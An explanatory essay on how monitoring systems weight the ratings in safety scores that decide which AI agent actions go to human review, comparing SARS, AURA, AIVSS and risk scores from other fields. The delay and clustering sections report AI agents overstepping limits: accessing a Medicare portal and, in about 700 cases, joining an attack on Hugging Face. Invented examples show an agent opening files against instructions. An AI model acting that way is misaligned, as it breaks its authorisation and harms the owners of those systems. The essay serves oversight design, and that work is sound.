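# Checking and revising the weights of an AI action safety score against observed outcomes

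## How a safety score combines ratings of an AI action

An action safety score is a number that a monitoring system computes for an action an AI agent is about to take. An agent here is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages, moving money or changing files. A busy agent takes more actions than a person can read, so the system uses the score to pick out the ones a person should see.

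A safety score combines ratings of an action's dimensions, which are the aspects that the system rates separately, such as how hard the action would be to undo. Each rating is usually a small number, often 0 to 3, and comes from a person, a set of rules or another language model that reads a description of the action. Each dimension has a weight that determines how much its rating adds to the total, which is the safety score. Despite the name, a higher score here means a riskier action. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the system stops the action or sends it to a human reviewer. Otherwise, the action runs.

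The weights are the hardest of these parts to defend. People will agree that deleting a database was irreversible, but they can't tell from the deletion itself whether irreversibility should count four times as much as a breach of instructions. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and whether it is a good choice depends at least partly on what happens after the actions go ahead.

### An illustrative rubric

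A small invented rubric makes the arithmetic concrete. None of its numbers comes from a real system. It has four dimensions, each with a rating from 0 (no concern) to 3 (the worst level): irreversibility, with a weight of 40; reach, meaning how many people or systems the action touches, with 30; data sensitivity, with 20; and departure from authorisation, meaning how far the action goes beyond what the user allowed, with 10. The score is a weighted sum:

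$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{dimensions}} \text{weight} \times \frac{\text{rating}}{3}$$

The weights add up to 100, so the score runs from 0 to 100, and review starts at 50.

The following two actions are also invented. In action X, at its user's request, the agent permanently deletes a folder of old files that its team shares. In action Y, the agent opens another team's internal configuration files after its user told it to stay in its own directory.

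| Dimension | Weight | X: rating | X: points | Y: rating | Y: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 40 | 3 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach | 30 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Data sensitivity | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Departure from authorisation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Score | | | 50 | | 26.7 |

X scores exactly at the threshold and goes to a reviewer. Y runs, even though it is the one that broke an instruction. Each step of irreversibility adds 13.3 points, four times the 3.3 points for each step of departure from authorisation. The worst possible departure adds only 10 points.

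The weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that low ratings on some dimensions offset a high rating on another. An action rated 3 on irreversibility and 0 on everything else scores 40 and runs without review, unless the designer adds a veto that overrides the total. The sum is also linear within each dimension, so a step from 0 to 1 adds as much to the score as a step from 2 to 3. The ratings are verbal labels with numbers attached, and the formula assumes that the gaps between them are equal, though nobody has measured them.

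### Three published scores

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) has almost the same form. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, built it to vet skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can install from a public marketplace. SARS therefore rates what a skill could do, before anyone runs it, rather than one action at a time. A language model reads the skill and gives 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions:

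- instruction fidelity risk (IFR), how easily injected text can steer the skill away from its purpose;
- data gravity (DG), how sensitive the data within its reach is;
- action irreversibility (AI), from read-only operations at 0 to deletions, payments and sent messages at 3;
- blast radius (BR), how many users or systems one successful attack would affect;
- chain amplification (CA), how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others.

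$$\text{SARS} = \frac{2\,\text{IFR} + 1.5\,\text{DG} + 1.5\,\text{AI} + 2\,\text{BR} + 2\,\text{CA}}{2.7}$$

The multipliers add up to 9 and the top rating is 3, so the largest possible sum is 27. Dividing the sum by 2.7 puts the score on a scale of 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 count as benign, 4.0 to 6.9 as suspicious, and 7.0 or more as malicious. The researchers run a suspicious skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and log its behaviour. The final verdict "malicious" requires a trace of harmful behaviour from that run.

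A skill might empty one of its user's own folders on a fixed schedule. It takes no free text, touches nothing sensitive, affects nobody else and adds nothing to other skills, so it gets a 3 on irreversibility and 0 on everything else. Its score is 4.5/2.7, or 1.67 out of 10, which counts as benign. The average harmless skill in the test set happens to get the same score, according to *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about a public leaderboard. Giving the folder-emptying skill the worst rating on data gravity as well would raise its score only to 3.33, which is still benign.

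This is defensible for SARS's original purpose. SARS is meant to find skills that an attacker could exploit, and a cleaning tool that deletes what it is supposed to delete is not an attack. The formula would work poorly for an operator deciding which actions need review, because permanent deletion on its own would never come near the threshold.

Irreversibility matters in SARS when other ratings are already high. In the leaderboard paper, Hossain and colleagues score an imaginary skill that searches a mailbox and deletes whatever matches the user's request. Its ratings, in the order of the formula, are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, which give a score of 7.2. They label this "high", keeping the cutoffs at 4 and 7 and adding a "critical" band from 9. If the skill moved messages to a recoverable bin instead, its irreversibility rating would drop to 1 and its score to 6.1, one band lower.

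AURA, the framework that Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose, is closer to the invented rubric, because it scores single actions. It adds a layer. The same action can carry different risks in different contexts, say on an untrusted website and on a company's own, so AURA first averages over contexts within each dimension and then sums over dimensions:

$$\gamma = \sum_{d} u_d \sum_{c} p_{c|d}\, s_{c,d} \qquad\qquad \gamma_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{\gamma}{\sum_d u_d}$$

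Here $s_{c,d}$ is the risk of the action on dimension *d* in context *c*, between 0 and 1; $u_d$ is the weight of the dimension; and $p_{c|d}$ is the weight of the context within that dimension. The context weights for each dimension add up to 1. The invented rubric is the special case with one context for each dimension. With more than one context, designers set weights in two places, perhaps without noticing. If an action is fully irreversible in one context and harmless in another, and the two contexts have equal weight, irreversibility contributes half its points.

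In the sample thresholds that Satta Chiris and Mishra offer, an action scoring below 30 is approved automatically, one scoring from 30 to 60 gets a safeguard such as a confirmation prompt, and one scoring higher goes to a human for a decision. Action X, at 50, would get a safeguard, and action Y would be approved. Satta Chiris and Mishra also compute a variance, which measures how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions and contexts. When the total is low and the variance is high, they advise a targeted review of the outliers. That would at least draw attention to a case like the folder-emptying skill, whose total is low because its one bad rating is combined with zeros.

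OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, takes another route in version 0.8 of AIVSS, its scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents. The starting point is a base score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale of 0 to 10 for software flaws. Assessors then give 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten factors that describe the agent, among them its autonomy, its tools, its memory across sessions and its ability to modify itself. They add up the ten numbers without any weights, which amounts to weighting them equally. The sum closes part of the gap between the base score and 10:

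$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[\text{base} + (10 - \text{base}) \times \frac{\text{factor sum}}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

*T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. *M* is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. In OWASP's example of an attacker who slowly shifts an assistant's goal, the base score is 2.1, the factors sum to 6.5, and the result is 7.1, or "high".

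The ten factors have equal weights in the sum, but how much a factor adds to the score depends on the flaw's base score. One factor at full strength adds about 0.77 points to the flaw above, but only about 0.06 to a flaw with a base score of 9.4, which is already close to the maximum of 10. The safeguard multiplier has a much larger effect. A rating of strong safeguards multiplies the score by 0.67, so the score cannot exceed 6.7. Since "high" starts at 7.0, no combination of the ten factors can then produce a high score.

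### Where the weights came from

Hossain and colleagues state in the leaderboard paper that the SARS weights are "a design choice, not a fitted parameter". They recalculate the score of one averaged profile with equal weights and find little change. This tests how sensitive the formula is to its weights, but does not show whether the weights reflect the harm.

Their reasons for the choice differ between the two papers. In the benchmark paper, Hossain and colleagues give a multiplier of 2 to hijacking, spread and chaining as the main drivers of risk, and 1.5 to data sensitivity and irreversibility, which make an attack worse but are not ways to attack. This reasoning assumes an attacker, but an agent can also cause harm without one, for example by misreading its instructions and deleting the wrong database. In the leaderboard paper, they give 2 to the dimensions that code scanners are least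 able to detect, and 1.5 to the other two because these tend to correlate with CVSS and would count the same severity twice. But they deliberately report SARS and CVSS as separate numbers in that paper, so the double counting arises only if a reader combines them. Anyone who uses SARS alone applies the lower weight on irreversibility without the CVSS score that was supposed to justify it.

Hossain and colleagues used 78 confirmed-malicious skills and 22 benign ones to measure how many malicious skills the system catches, but they did not fit the weights to these cases. Their published average ratings for the skills still allow a rough comparison between the weights and how well each dimension separates the two groups. Irreversibility has the widest gap of the five dimensions, averaging about 1.85 when pooled over the malicious skills and 0.14 for the benign ones. Chain amplification has the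 narrowest gap, about 2.05 against 1.00, yet its weight is 2, while irreversibility's is 1.5.

This is weak evidence for changing the weights. The labels record malice rather than harm, and a gap between averages does not show whether a dimension adds information once the other four are known. The ratings also vary with the language model that gives them. Across the models the researchers tried, the mean SARS on the same skills ranged from 1.74 to 5.57. Still, the comparison does not support the lower weight on irreversibility. Hossain and colleagues treat the question as open in the leaderboard paper, where they suggest that safety researchers use its collection of skills to study which dimensions are associated with observed harm.

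For AURA, Satta Chiris and Mishra drew the core dimensions from 11 governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Accountability appears in all 11 and fairness in 10. Agreement among the frameworks is a reasonable basis for choosing dimensions, but it gives little evidence of how much harm each one predicts. Users set the weights. In one example, core dimensions get 50% of the weight, dimensions specific to the field get 40%, and those specific to the action get 10%. Satta Chiris and Mishra also mention equal weights and weights proportional to the number of contexts in which a dimension applies.

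When AURA detects high uncertainty during use, it asks a human operator questions and adjusts its weights based on the answers. But those answers are judgements about an action under assessment, and the operator may give them before the action is taken. In the case study, a web agent filling in a sign-up form scores 58 and has to confirm the user's email address before it submits the form. Satta Chiris and Mishra list fewer unintended registrations among the benefits, but they give no counts and do not compare the weights with outcomes.

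OWASP calls the 0.67 for strong safeguards a "provisional anchor" that it set by consensus, and it plans to calibrate the value as organisations report how well safeguards work. It offers no comparable test for weighting the ten factors equally. It surveyed its contributors in December 2025, but the survey asked how severe they considered ten categories of risk, not how much each factor should count. The answers fit the scores in the worked examples loosely at best. Contributors placed goal manipulation near the top, but the example for that category has the lowest score of the ten. This mismatch proves little because each example is a single scenario. OWASP describes the survey as an external validation signal, but that seems too generous because the respondents contributed to the project.

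### Reweighting and rescaling

Reweighting changes the weights relative to one another and can reverse the order of two actions. If irreversibility and departure from authorisation swapped weights in the invented rubric, X would fall from 50 to 20 and Y would rise from 26.7 to 56.7. Rescaling changes only how the total maps to a probability of harm. For example, an operator who had assumed that a score of 50 means harm in 5 cases out of 100 might learn that it means harm in only 2 (these figures are also invented). The operator could then correct the stated risk, and X would still rank above Y.

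The divisor of 2.7 in SARS also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it shrinks every total by the same proportion, but *M* in AIVSS differs between flaws and can change their order. None of the three scores attaches a probability of harm to its totals. Their bands are labeled with words such as "benign" and "high", so an operator who wanted to correct a probability would first have to estimate one from records of outcomes.

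## Weights that express values and weights that predict harm

The invented rubric gives irreversibility a weight of 40 and data sensitivity a weight of 20. A designer could defend that ratio by saying that permanent damage is twice as bad as the exposure of private data. The numbers would then be value weights, which represent how bad one kind of harm is compared with another. If the designer instead says that irreversible actions lead to harm more often, they are predictive weights, which represent how strongly a rating predicts harm. Records of past actions can show that a predictive weight is wrong but not that a value weight is, so anyone checking a weight has to know which kind it is.

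### Value weights and the range effect

Value weights come from decision analysis, the study of choices between options that differ in several respects. In the theory Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, an analyst scores each respect from 0 at one end of the range under consideration to 1 at the other. The weight is the value of crossing that whole range while everything else stays the same. Because weights compare the value of crossing one range with the value of crossing another, they have no meaning until someone has fixed the ends of both.

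Swing weighting is a way to get such weights from a person. The assessor imagines an action rated 0 on every dimension and picks the rating they would least like to see jump to 3. That jump gets 100 points, and the assessor scores the other jumps relative to it. An assessor might give 100 to irreversibility, 75 to reach, 50 to data sensitivity and 25 to departure from authorisation. These add up to 250, so dividing each by 2.5 gives 40, 30, 20 and 10, the weights of the invented rubric.

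Suppose a 3 on data sensitivity meant a leak of medical records. The firm moves its agent to a project where the most sensitive file is an internal phone list, and somebody rewrites the rating guide so that the phone list gets a 3. If leaking the list is a tenth as bad, the jump is worth 5 points instead of 50, and the weight should fall from 20 to about 2.4. If the weight stays at 20, a leak of the phone list adds as much to the score as a leak of medical records used to.

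People easily make this mistake. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that when people directly stated how important each attribute was, their weights did not change with its range. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested two methods and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who don't know the mathematics also assess weights from importance alone. Hossain and colleagues' reasons for the SARS multipliers have the same weakness, because they concern the role a dimension plays in an attack and not how much worse a score of 3 is than a score of 0.

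### Predictive weights

A predictive weight is a coefficient in a model that forecasts an outcome. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a given software flaw, shows how different such a number is from a value weight. For the original version, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, took 25,159 published flaws, 3.7% of which attackers had exploited within a year, and modelled the probability *p* of exploitation as

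$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_k b_k x_k$$

where each $x_k$ is a feature of the flaw and $b_k$ is its coefficient. One more unit of a feature multiplies the odds of exploitation by $e^{b_k}$ if the other features stay the same. Ready-made attack code has a coefficient of 2.00, so it multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A flaw in a Microsoft product gets 2.44, which multiplies them by 11.5, and a flaw in an Apple product gets −1.92, which cuts them to about a seventh.

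Jacobs and colleagues attribute the Microsoft figure to how widespread the company's products are and how long attackers have targeted them. The figure does not mean that an attack on an Apple user matters less. A feature's predictive weight can be very different from how much people care about that feature morally.

### How one number does both jobs

The weights in an action safety score usually mix the two meanings, and a little algebra shows how. The expected loss of an action is the probability that it causes harm times the average severity of the harm when it comes. Suppose that each step up on dimension *d* multiplies the probability by $2^{b_d}$ and the severity by $2^{v_d}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

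$$\log_2(\text{expected loss}) = \text{constant} + \sum_d (b_d + v_d) \times \text{rating}_d$$

An additive score can represent the logarithm of expected loss, but each weight is then the sum of a predictive part and a severity part, and you can't tell from the weight alone how large each part is.

Suppose that in the invented rubric, every 10 points of weight stand for one doubling of expected loss per step. (This comes to a factor of about a billion over the whole scale, which is surely too much, but a smaller factor wouldn't change the argument.) Irreversibility has a weight of 40, so each step doubles expected loss four times. One designer may have chosen 40 to represent one doubling of the probability of harm and three of its severity, while another may have meant three of probability and one of severity. If the logs later show that irreversible actions lead to harm no more often than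 other actions with the same ratings elsewhere, each designer should remove the doublings meant for probability. The first should cut the weight to 30 and the second to 10. An operator who inherits the number 40 without its explanation can't tell which correction to make.

The remedy is to keep the two parts in separate columns. In the invented figures below, one kind of action sometimes causes a privacy breach and another sometimes causes an outage.

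| Harm | Probability | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy breach | 2% | 50 | 1 |
| Outage | 0.5% | 400 | 2 |
| Privacy breach, revalued | 2% | 150 | 3 |

At first the action that risks an outage looks worse. If the operator decides that a breach is worth 150 units instead of 50, the breach figure rises to 3 and the action that risks a breach now looks worse. The two are equal when a breach is worth 100 units. Ten thousand actions of each kind still produce about 200 breaches and 50 outages, because the decision changes only the weight. The breach figure would also reach 3 if the severity stayed at 50 and an analyst found from the logs that the probability of a breach was 6%. That would be a discovery about the agent, and the analyst could make it without asking anyone what a breach is worth.

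### Whether outcomes should set the weights

There is a tempting argument for leaving the whole matter to the records:

1. The score exists to reduce harm.
2. How strongly each dimension is linked to harm is a matter of fact.
3. Outcomes reveal that fact.
4. Therefore, outcomes should set the weights.

Premise 3 requires good records, which an operator may not have. Even with perfect records, the conclusion doesn't follow, because in the table all three premises can be true while the choice between 50 and 150 remains open. The premises show only that outcomes should set the predictive part of each weight. The full conclusion also requires that different kinds of harm already share a common unit. They sometimes nearly do, for instance when every loss is a sum of money that the same company pays.

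Premise 1 depends on what counts as harm. An agent might read private files without permission, copy nothing, tell nobody and cause no loss. If the log records only losses, a thousand such actions will all appear harmless. The weight for departures from authorisation should then drop from 10 to 0, unless such departures lead to losses in other cases. Action Y, in which the agent opened another team's files against instructions, would lose 10 of its 26.7 points, the only points it received for the breach itself.

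Many people would object that this leaves out the wrong the agent did. A long tradition in moral philosophy holds that some acts wrong a person whatever their consequences. Reading someone's private papers is a natural example, even if the owner never finds out. On this view, the log shows nothing because it has no column for the wrong itself, which is what matters.

A defender of the argument can reply that the operator should add the column. A breach of authorisation happens at a particular time and place, so a log can record it like any other outcome. I think this reply is right about the bookkeeping, but a defender who makes it gives up most of what the argument was meant to establish.

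Once an unauthorised read counts as an outcome, an action with that rating produces it almost every time, so there is almost nothing left to predict. The weight then depends on how bad the breach is in itself. At 2 units, a breach that is certain to happen has the same expected loss as the 0.5% chance of an outage in the table, and at 0.1 units it has a twentieth of that. Nobody can determine from a log whether 2 or 0.1 is right. Some objectors will refuse to name any number because they think no amount of convenience elsewhere makes up for the breach, so they are asking for a veto rather than a larger weight.

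### Severity and likelihood as separate scores

Software security keeps values and predictions in separate scoring systems, CVSS and EPSS, both run by the industry body FIRST. A heading in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk", and FIRST builds that score on expert judgement. NIST (2022) tested how well the version 3 equation captured the opinion of the experts who maintain it. That is a reasonable test of weights that express values, but it gives no evidence about what attackers do. EPSS now provides a daily estimate of the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not estimate the impact of an attack.

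The separation is easy to lose in practice. Jacobs and colleagues describe how organisations came to treat CVSS as a measure of risk. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, required firms to fix every flaw that scored above 4.0, however unlikely an attack was.

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared how well CVSS, a severity score, and EPSS, a forecast of exploitation, identify the flaws that are later exploited. The study reconstructed the scores of 38,368 flaws from 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication and took the top 5%, or 1,919 flaws, under each system. In the following 180 days, 40 of the 38,368 flaws entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The EPSS list included 16 of these and the CVSS list included 5. The CVSS list was largely arbitrary, because a tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of its places from flaws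 that all scored 9.8, but even the best possible tie-break would have caught only 9.

In the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 exploited flaws and EPSS caught 3, but a different tie-breaking rule could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5. These are too few cases to confirm or overturn the 2025 result. Martinuz and Ceravolo also counted only exploitation, which is what EPSS forecasts. They gave a flaw used to take down a hospital the same weight as one used to deface a web page, so the comparison can't show whether CVSS ranks severity well.

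Defenders often use the two scores together, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). Multiplying them does not give an expected loss, which is probability times severity, because CVSS scores are closer to ranks than to amounts. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it means twice the damage. To calculate expected loss, an operator needs a severity scale on which twice the number means twice the harm.

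### PSI 90, a composite of frequency and harm

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has such a scale for hospital complications. Its composite, Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90), combines a hospital's rates of bedsores, falls, sepsis and other complications into one number. The weights were originally based only on how often each complication occurred. Accidental punctures and lacerations had 43.9% of the total weight, and hip fractures, which are rare but much worse for the patient, had 0.18%.

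Zrelak, Utter and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating harms into the weighting*, replaced these weights with ones that also reflect harm:

$$\text{weight} \propto \text{volume} \times \sum_{h} \text{excess harm}_h \times \text{disutility}_h$$

Volume is the number of times the complication occurs nationally. Excess harm is how much more often a bad result *h* follows in patients with the complication than in comparable patients without it. Disutility says how bad that result is, from 0 for no effect on the patient's life to 1 for death. For respiratory failure after surgery, their figures work out as follows:

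| What follows | Excess harm | Disutility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 180 days | 0.186 | 1 | 0.186 |
| Tracheostomy | 0.140 | 0.114 | 0.016 |
| Nursing facility stay of 26 days or more | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Extra days in hospital | 7.1 days | 0.0003 per day | 0.002 |
| Days in a nursing facility | 4.7 days | 0.0002 per day | 0.001 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.052 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
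| Total | | | 0.222 |

The excess harms are estimates from Medicare claims, and better data could correct them. The disutilities are value judgements. Zrelak and colleagues took some of these values from published studies of how people rate states of health. For the rest, they had three nurses and eight physicians rank the outcomes, fitted a curve relating the rankings to the published values, and then lowered several figures that seemed too high.

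The weights changed partly because of the harm estimates and partly because the definitions changed at the same time. The new definitions explain nearly all of the fall in the weight of punctures and lacerations from 43.9% to 0.7%, since frequency alone would have given a weight of 0.8% under those definitions. The harm estimates lowered the weight of bleeding after surgery, which is common and usually survivable, from 25.7% to 8.5%, and raised the weight of sepsis from 12.0% to 21.6%.

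Zrelak and colleagues also varied the disutilities at random by up to 15%, repeating this 1,000 times, and more than 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. This suggests that small errors in the disutilities have little effect on the ranking, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of real disagreement. Random errors partly cancel out, and a patient who thinks lifelong dialysis is half as bad as death, rather than a third as bad, disagrees with the table by much more than 15%.

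A component's weight can change a lot even when every judgement of harm stays the same. In AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), bedsores have 21.9% of the weight, up from 6.0% in the version by Zrelak and colleagues. Their harm weight is still 0.308, based on claims from 2012 and 2013. Their share of the total weight rose because they made up 14.3% of the recorded complications in the data for 2020 to 2022, up from 3.3% in the earlier data.

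An operator of AI agents could borrow the harm part of this formula but should be careful with the volume part. PSI 90 measures a hospital's whole record, so a common complication should get more weight than a rare one of equal severity. A safety score is used to decide about a single action, so it should depend on how likely that action is to cause harm, not on how many others like it the agent takes that week.

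### Weights for an insurer

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, come closer to the case of AI agents. They propose a way to price insurance against losses that agents cause, and they score each action in an agent's log as

$$r = \alpha\,\bigl(w_\beta\,\sigma(\beta) + w_\gamma\,\gamma + w_\delta\,\delta + w_\epsilon\,\epsilon\bigr)$$

Here α is irreversibility, β is the blast radius (which the function σ maps to a range from 0 to 1), γ is uncertainty, δ is how early or late the action comes, and ε is attribution, meaning how well the logs would support a claim that the agent caused the loss. The weights differ by field. Attribution gets 0.50 in finance and 0.25 in coding, while blast radius gets 0.20 in finance and 0.35 in coding. Xu and colleagues say these weights "encode domain economics rather than purely statistical fit", so they express values,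 or at least an insurer's priorities.

In the worked example, a coding agent runs a migration on a live database, and the action scores 0.621. The same ratings would give about 0.675 with the finance weights, but the migration is equally likely to go wrong with either set.

Xu and colleagues next combine the action scores into a total *R* for the session and convert it into a probability of failure, $\hat p = \sigma(aR + b)$. They need records labelled with outcomes only to fit *a* and *b*. Fitting these rescales the total, so it keeps the sessions in the same order, or reverses the order if *a* is negative. It therefore can't show that blast radius should have more weight relative to attribution.

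The weights affect probability as well as severity, because they determine *R* and *R* determines the probability, so the division of labour is not clean. Good evidence of who caused a loss therefore raises the estimated chance of a failure, even though it doesn't make a failure more likely. The expected claim is then multiplied by attribution again, so attribution counts twice.

The score seems only modestly less accurate than a neural network trained on the raw logs. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, the score ranked a random failure above a random success 63.7% of the time, against 67.6% for the network. Xu and colleagues accept the gap because a claims adjuster can inspect the score. They also report that irreversibility matters most among the dimensions, but they tested this on simulated logs whose irreversibility ratings they had generated from the true probability of failure, so the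 result is weak evidence about real agents.

The formula multiplies everything else by irreversibility, and Xu and colleagues rate all read-only actions 0 on irreversibility. The agent that reads private files without permission therefore scores 0, however sensitive the files are. That score may be acceptable to an insurer who pays only for provable losses, but it is wrong for the owner of the files, and refitting *a* and *b* would not change it.

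### Scoring to predict and scoring to prevent

Even if a score is meant only to predict harm, its designers must still choose how it will be used. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking and bus companies, scores carriers on the violations that inspectors find and gives more serious violations more weight. *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a report by a National Academies expert panel, distinguishes two aims for such a score. If the agency wants to predict which carriers will crash, it should put more weight on past crashes and use only the violations that strongly predict crashes. If it wants to prevent crashes by changing how carriers behave, it can put less weight on past crashes and count a broader set of violations that reveal a careless company.

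The panel's example is a truck with "minor lights out". A dead marker lamp may never cause a crash, but a company that neglects its lamps may neglect its brakes as well. The prevention aim still depends on the factual assumption that careless carriers crash more, which the agency's figures support. Carriers with no category over the agency's limit had 2.69 crashes per 100 vehicles, those with one had 4.26, and those with five or more had 7.17. One of the seven categories is the past crash rate itself, which accounts for some of the pattern.

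An unauthorised read that does no damage may be comparable to a dead lamp on a truck. If the score only decides whether to stop the current action, the read should get few points beyond those the operator assigns to the breach itself. If somebody also reviews the scores each month and tightens the permissions of agents that keep overstepping, a higher weight can be justified by the harm that repeated overstepping leads to later. This assumes that an agent that ignores small limits will also ignore large ones. The trucking evidence can't establish that, because it concerns companies with managers and maintenance budgets, so the operator would have to check it in the agents' own logs.

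## Which outcomes are recorded and which go unseen

Logs must record what followed each action before anyone can use them to check whether agents that overstep small limits go on to cause larger harm. Some outcomes go unrecorded because nobody looks for them or because they take months to appear. When someone stops an action because of its safety score, nobody can observe what it would have caused.

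### What an outcome record needs

Recording only "harm" or "no harm" omits most of the information an operator needs later. Five categories cover the actions that have some known result. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | A loss occurred and nobody reversed it | The agent deletes a shared folder and a team redoes two days of work |
| Contained harm | A loss began and somebody limited it | An administrator restores the folder from a backup within an hour |
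| Near miss | Harm could have followed but did not | The agent deletes the folder the day after the team finished with it |
| Breach without harm | The agent broke an instruction and nobody lost anything | Action Y, in which the agent opened another team's files |
| No harm | The action ran and nothing bad followed | The agent deletes a folder that nobody needed |

When a reviewer stops an action, nobody sees what it would have done. It was a near miss if it would have caused harm, but that is the reviewer's opinion. The safest entry is "unseen", with the reviewer's opinion in a separate field. If the logging software records "no harm" by default, every successful intervention counts as evidence that the stopped action was safe.

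Each record also needs a severity, in a unit such as money or hours of work lost. For contained harm, it should include both the actual loss and an estimate of the loss without the rescue, because the loss that remained after the administrator's quick work doesn't show how bad the deletion was.

The record should also include the cause of the harm. If a disk fails on the same afternoon that an agent deletes a folder, files lost to the disk failure should not be blamed on the agent's action. Where the action did cause the harm, the entry should include how it did so, for example because the files could not be recovered or because the wrong people read them. An analyst can then check whether the harm came through the dimension that was rated high.

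### Freezing the ratings

The ratings have to be final before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, knowledge of the outcome affects them, and a dimension appears to predict harm when it only describes harm that has already happened.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) demonstrated the underlying bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, which reports five experiments with undergraduates. In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He recovers in one version of the case and dies in the other. Participants rated the physician's decision on a seven-point scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

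In Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants had all the information the physician had, and the outcome added nothing to it, but they still rated the decision higher when the patient lived. With monetary gambles, participants also rated a choice higher if the rejected option turned out badly. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such judgements, but their own ratings showed the effect.

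The bias in the first experiment was fairly small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Each participant saw both versions of a case, which may have helped them stay consistent. When Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version, the bias was about 0.77 standard deviations. An assessor who rates an agent's action after an incident also sees only one version, the one with the outcome that occurred.

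Judging whether a decision was good is a different task from rating how irreversible an action was, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But even if knowing the outcome changes only a few ratings, it can badly distort the statistics. Suppose an agent makes 200 deletions, all correctly rated 2 for irreversibility, and 10 of them cause harm (invented figures). After the incidents, the assessors raise 8 of those 10 ratings to 3. The log now has 8 deletions rated 3, all harmful, and 192 rated 2, of which 2 were harmful. Irreversibility now looks like an almost perfect predictor of harm, although the harmful deletions originally had the same rating as the rest.

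Assessors will sometimes find that an early rating was wrong, for instance because a backup they had relied on did not exist. They can add a dated correction, which analysts can use to improve the rating guide. To check the weights, though, analysts should use the first rating, because the score was based on it. A language model that gives ratings should also see only what was available before the action, and the log should include the model version, given how much the ratings of SARS varied between models.

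### Delay

In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to a Medicare portal. OpenAI knew of it in August and reported it to the US government in September. An analyst at OpenAI who checked June's actions at the end of July would have found nothing wrong with this one, and the government could not have counted it until September. The record therefore needs the dates of the action, the harm, its discovery and any report to others.

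Delay would do little damage to the weights if every kind of harm took equally long to surface. The estimates would all be too low by the same proportion. But people usually notice a missing folder when they next need it, while a leak can stay hidden until somebody misuses the data. For dimension *d*, the harm rate that an analyst sees after time *t* is

$$\text{observed rate}_d(t) = \text{true rate}_d \times F_d(t)$$

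where $F_d(t)$ is the share of that kind of harm that has come to light by then. Suppose that irreversible actions and actions on sensitive data both cause harm 4% of the time. If 90% of bad deletions but only 25% of leaks surface within 30 days, a check after 30 days finds rates of 3.6% and 1%. Data sensitivity looks less than a third as dangerous as irreversibility. The analyst might cut its weight, and the missing leaks would turn up after the change.

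The usual protection is a fixed follow-up period, long enough for the slowest harm that matters to appear, during which an action's outcome counts as pending. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked at whether software flaws were exploited within 180 days. If the period is long, the agent, its tools and its permissions may have changed by the time the results are in. An operator can use a short period for deletions and outages and a long one for leaks, provided that nobody directly compares rates from the two.

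### One incident or seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. An operator could log this as one harmful outcome or as 700. If the operator logged 700 and had 20 other incidents that year, the ratings of those 700 agents would make up 97% of its evidence about harm.

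The agents were not independent. They worked on the same evaluation at the same time and exchanged messages. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such a cluster contains. If *m* cases come from one cluster and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 700 agents and a correlation of 1, the answer is 1. With a correlation of 0.5 it is still only 2, and even with 0.1 it is about 10. For estimating how often something goes wrong, then, one incident is much nearer the truth than 700.

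The record should still list the individual agents under the incident, because an operator needs that larger count to know how many actions reviewers would have had to stop. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out of the incident are informative too. If both groups had faced the same circumstances, the evaluation they shared could not explain a difference in the ratings of their earlier actions.

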